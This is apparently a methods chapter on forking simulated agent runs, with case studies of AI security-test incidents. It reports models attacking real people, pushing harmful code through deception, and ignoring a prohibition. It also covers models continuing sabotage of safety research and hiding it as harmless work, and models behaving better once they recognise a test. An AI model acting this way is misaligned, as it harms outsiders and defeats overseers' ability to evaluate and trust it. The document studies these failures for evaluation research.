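### Choosing the pasts and the fork points

Forks of a single parent run share its history up to the point where they branch, and the parent's own outcome may be unusual for that history. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic then restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript. The model continued the attack in most of the new branches, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The branches gave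 a more accurate picture of how the model behaves given that history, but they cannot show how it behaves given other histories.

Adding parents fixes this only for the starting conditions those parents cover. If every parent starts with a full lake and the same ten character descriptions, the runs provide no evidence about half-empty lakes or other characters. To extend the claim to those cases, the researcher has to vary the lake level and the characters between parents.

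Researchers also tend to fork at striking moments, such as just before a betrayal, because those moments need explaining. This makes sense for studying what caused the betrayal, but the resulting sample misrepresents typical behaviour because it leaves out calm rounds.

The simplest remedy is to choose the fork points with a random number generator before anyone reads the logs. If the claim is about societies at round 150, researchers should fork every parent at that round. If it is about a typical round, they can use the generator to choose from all the rounds of all the parents.

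Random choice makes poor use of branches when the important states are rare. Thirty forks at round 150 would include about three quarrels, too few to estimate what follows one. The researcher can instead fork each kind of situation equally often and weight the results:

$$\hat P = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the share of branches from situation *k* that collapse and $w_k$ is the share of independent histories in that situation. With ten branches from each row of the table, the unweighted collapse rate would be about 45 percent, and weighting would bring it back to 20.5. Splitting, the method for estimating rare collapses, builds such weights into its design.

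The weights have to come from histories that nobody selected for their outcomes. The researcher also has to choose states at random within each situation, because forking only the most bitter quarrels would reintroduce the bias. A situation that never occurred in the sample gets a weight of zero, even though it may matter. If 100 independent histories contain no theft, theft could still occur in up to 3.6 percent of histories.

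### Short branches and late forks

A ten-round branch shows only how agents first respond to a warning. If the warning leads them to catch less, and this restraint has a 2 percent chance of ending in each later round, it will last ten rounds in 82 percent of branches, 50 rounds in 36 percent and 200 rounds in 2 percent. A study that used only short branches would therefore report the restraint as lasting, even though it slowly fades.

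Longer branches can help show whether an effect lasts, but not every branch has to be long. The researcher can run most branches for 50 rounds and a random few for 200, recording the outcome at several points to see whether the effect has levelled off. An effect that is steady for 200 rounds may still disappear later. If the agents know when the run will end, extending it can also change their behaviour, since they may stop conserving fish near the last round.

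A late fork has a different weakness, which is that the measured effect can depend heavily on the parent's history. By round 150, most societies have either adopted a quota or failed to, and every branch inherits that outcome from its parent. Suppose 60 percent of histories have a quota by then, and the warning raises the final stock by 2 percentage points where there is a quota and by 18 where there is none. A researcher who forked only one parent, and happened to choose one with a quota, would conclude that warnings hardly matter. The average effect over many parents would be 8.4 points.

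Even with many parents, the researcher can't tell whether a warning would have helped a quota to form. Testing that requires forking before round 20, or giving the warning at round 5 in a set of independent histories. An early warning can change the mix of situations at round 150 as well as what follows from each of them, so its total effect may be much larger than 8.4 points. Early forks require more rounds, and no fork comes before the model's training or the instructions in its first prompt, so the norm was partly settled before round zero if the agents arrive with a strong preference for quotas.

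### What forks can establish

Forks are a poor way to measure a long-run average and a good way to answer three narrower questions.

A single branch can show that a behaviour is possible. One theft disproves the claim that these agents never steal, provided the checkpoint is sound and the society could have reached that state. Establishing the claim is much harder, because a hundred branches without a theft from one state leave every other state untested.

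Repeated branches show whether a behaviour from the parent run recurs. If agent 7 steals in 18 of 20 branches, its theft in the parent run was not just due to one random draw.

Edited branches show whether the behaviour depends on a particular feature of the past. If deleting a broken promise reduces the thefts from 18 to 3, the promise mattered in that state. Independent histories are much weaker evidence of this, because a history with a broken promise will differ from one without it in many other ways.

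Forks can also put a floor under the long-run average. Since no probability is negative,

$$\bar P(Y \mid d) \ge \pi(s)\,P(Y \mid s, d)$$

for any one state or kind of state. If quarrels arise in 10 percent of histories and 90 percent of them end in collapse, then at least 9 percent of all histories collapse, whatever happens in the rest.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident

A real case shows how much the answer depends on where a test begins. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents attempt a difficult attack on a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left their internet access on and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, of which 10 contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious run, an agent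 tried to get harmful code into a real software project through deception. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The rate varied widely across the seven models, and none matched the overall 8 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5. That model had 43 runs in total, so its rate was 21 percent. The other run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and no such actions.

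Mythos 5's true rate in this exercise would probably lie between 11 and 35 percent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Although the incident mainly concerns agents working alone, that agent's actions became part of other agents' environment, as happens in a society. Some runs also had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

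UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a later study of the models' alignment (whether they reliably act as intended and respect the limits they have been given). In that study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run from just before a harmful step. They replaced the run's full history with the kind of summary that the agent software writes when a history grows too long, first correcting words that described real people as simulated. Another model generated fictional results for the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

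They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which indicated in different ways that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and ran 25 branches of up to 50 turns at each level. Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every branch, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 87 percent. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 branches.

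This is good evidence that the behaviour recurs from that state. An outright prohibition earlier in the run made a large difference, while information about the target made none that the study could detect. Anthropic found, however, that in one of its own incidents, clues that an attack was unauthorised significantly reduced Claude Opus 4.7's attack rate.

When asked directly after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it attacked as often as before when it resumed the task. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the target was simulated, although a second model judged in 18 of 25 branches that the new evidence suggested the target was real. Surveying the agents of a fishery about the quota could similarly mislead a researcher about what they would do.

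The forked runs do not show that Mythos 5 attacks in nearly all security exercises, because they began after the agent had chosen its target and done much of the preparation. Most of the original runs never reached that point. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. An earlier fork could therefore have produced a much lower attack rate.

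Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 different simulated exercises. This is closer to an average, though every exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, which is itself a particular kind of past. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning stated that the results it received were fabricated:

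| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever reached this final step, but all three frequently continued the attack when replays started them midway through the original incident. Part of the gap arises because the replays also counted preparing for an attack. The rest is probably because these models were more likely to continue an attack already under way than to start one.

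Two of the low figures could be misleading. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text before the planned end in 153 of its 200 runs, and the researchers think its rate could have been higher in longer runs. GPT-5.5 never delivered harmful code, but its reasoning shows that this was mainly because it expected practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 also never delivered any, but it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The two models' rates could therefore be quite different if attacks became easier.

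### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that a replay is a test. The test will overstate misconduct if the model treats its surroundings as simulated and does things it would avoid in the real world, and will understate misconduct if the model behaves better than usual because it recognises that somebody is checking its conduct.

Let *r* be the share of branches in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate is then

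$$P_{\text{test}} = r\,P_{\text{recognised}} + (1-r)\,P_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 10 percent of tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 18 percent. If a newer version recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, even though both versions behave the same way in tests they don't recognise.

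The replays may contain a change of this kind. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and reasoned more often that they might be in an alignment test. The published rates fit two explanations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

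Sorting the branches by whether the model mentions a test helps only a little. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of its runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers. In other cases, the model may have recognized the test during the run without mentioning it in its reasoning. Branches with and without a mention may also differ in other ways, such as how convincing the invented results were.

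When Anthropic replicated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models took the action only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly said this about real people. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from ordinary work contained reasoning about being in a simulation. Because this excuse also appears in real use, it does not make a bad test result irrelevant. The clarifications add to this argument, since Mythos 5 kept attacking when its summary stated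 that the target was real. They do not settle how GPT-6 Astra would behave in a real exercise, because it called the results fabricated in its reasoning in nearly nine runs out of ten.

For a simulated society, the problem affects some conclusions more than others. The fishery was never real, so a faithful branch is no more artificial than its parent. If the agents in both groups of branches treat the lake as a game, comparing the groups still shows what the warning does in that society, but it may not show what similar agents would do with a real fishery. The comparison may be unreliable if the restore or the intervention gives one group extra clues, such as an edited memory in an unfamiliar style.

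### Continuing from partly completed misconduct

Earlier in 2026, UK AISI tested whether four Claude models, working as research assistants inside an AI company, would deliberately try to undermine research on AI safety. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes two versions of the test. In one, the model started a task normally. In the other, a separate model first wrote a realistic history in which sabotage had begun. The researchers cut this history at various points and had the tested model carry on from there.

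| Model | Sabotage from a normal start | Continued sabotage already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

The 7 percent estimates how often Mythos Preview continues sabotage when its history already contains some. UK AISI calls this evidence less direct because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. If a model never starts sabotage and never takes over work from one that has, its overall sabotage rate is zero, whatever its rate in the second column.

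A researcher also cannot simply multiply 7 percent by the chance that Mythos Preview starts sabotage, because a different model wrote the histories. Macar and colleagues found that models often return to their own plans after text they would not have written, so a model that had started the sabotage itself might be far more likely to continue. UK AISI suggests that models that continue misconduct may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is still unclear.

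When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its output presented the work as harmless in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who read only the messages between agents could miss most of these cases. Test recognition is a problem here too, because all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which may partly explain Opus 4.7's zero.

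These conditional rates matter more in a society than for an agent working alone because agents routinely take over one another's work, which UK AISI gives as one reason for the test. If sabotage were already under way in 5 percent of a group's handovers, and the next agent continued it 7 percent of the time, about one handover in 290 would lead to further sabotage. Researchers would have to measure the 5 percent in complete runs of the group, since a continuation test starts only after the first agent has begun the sabotage.
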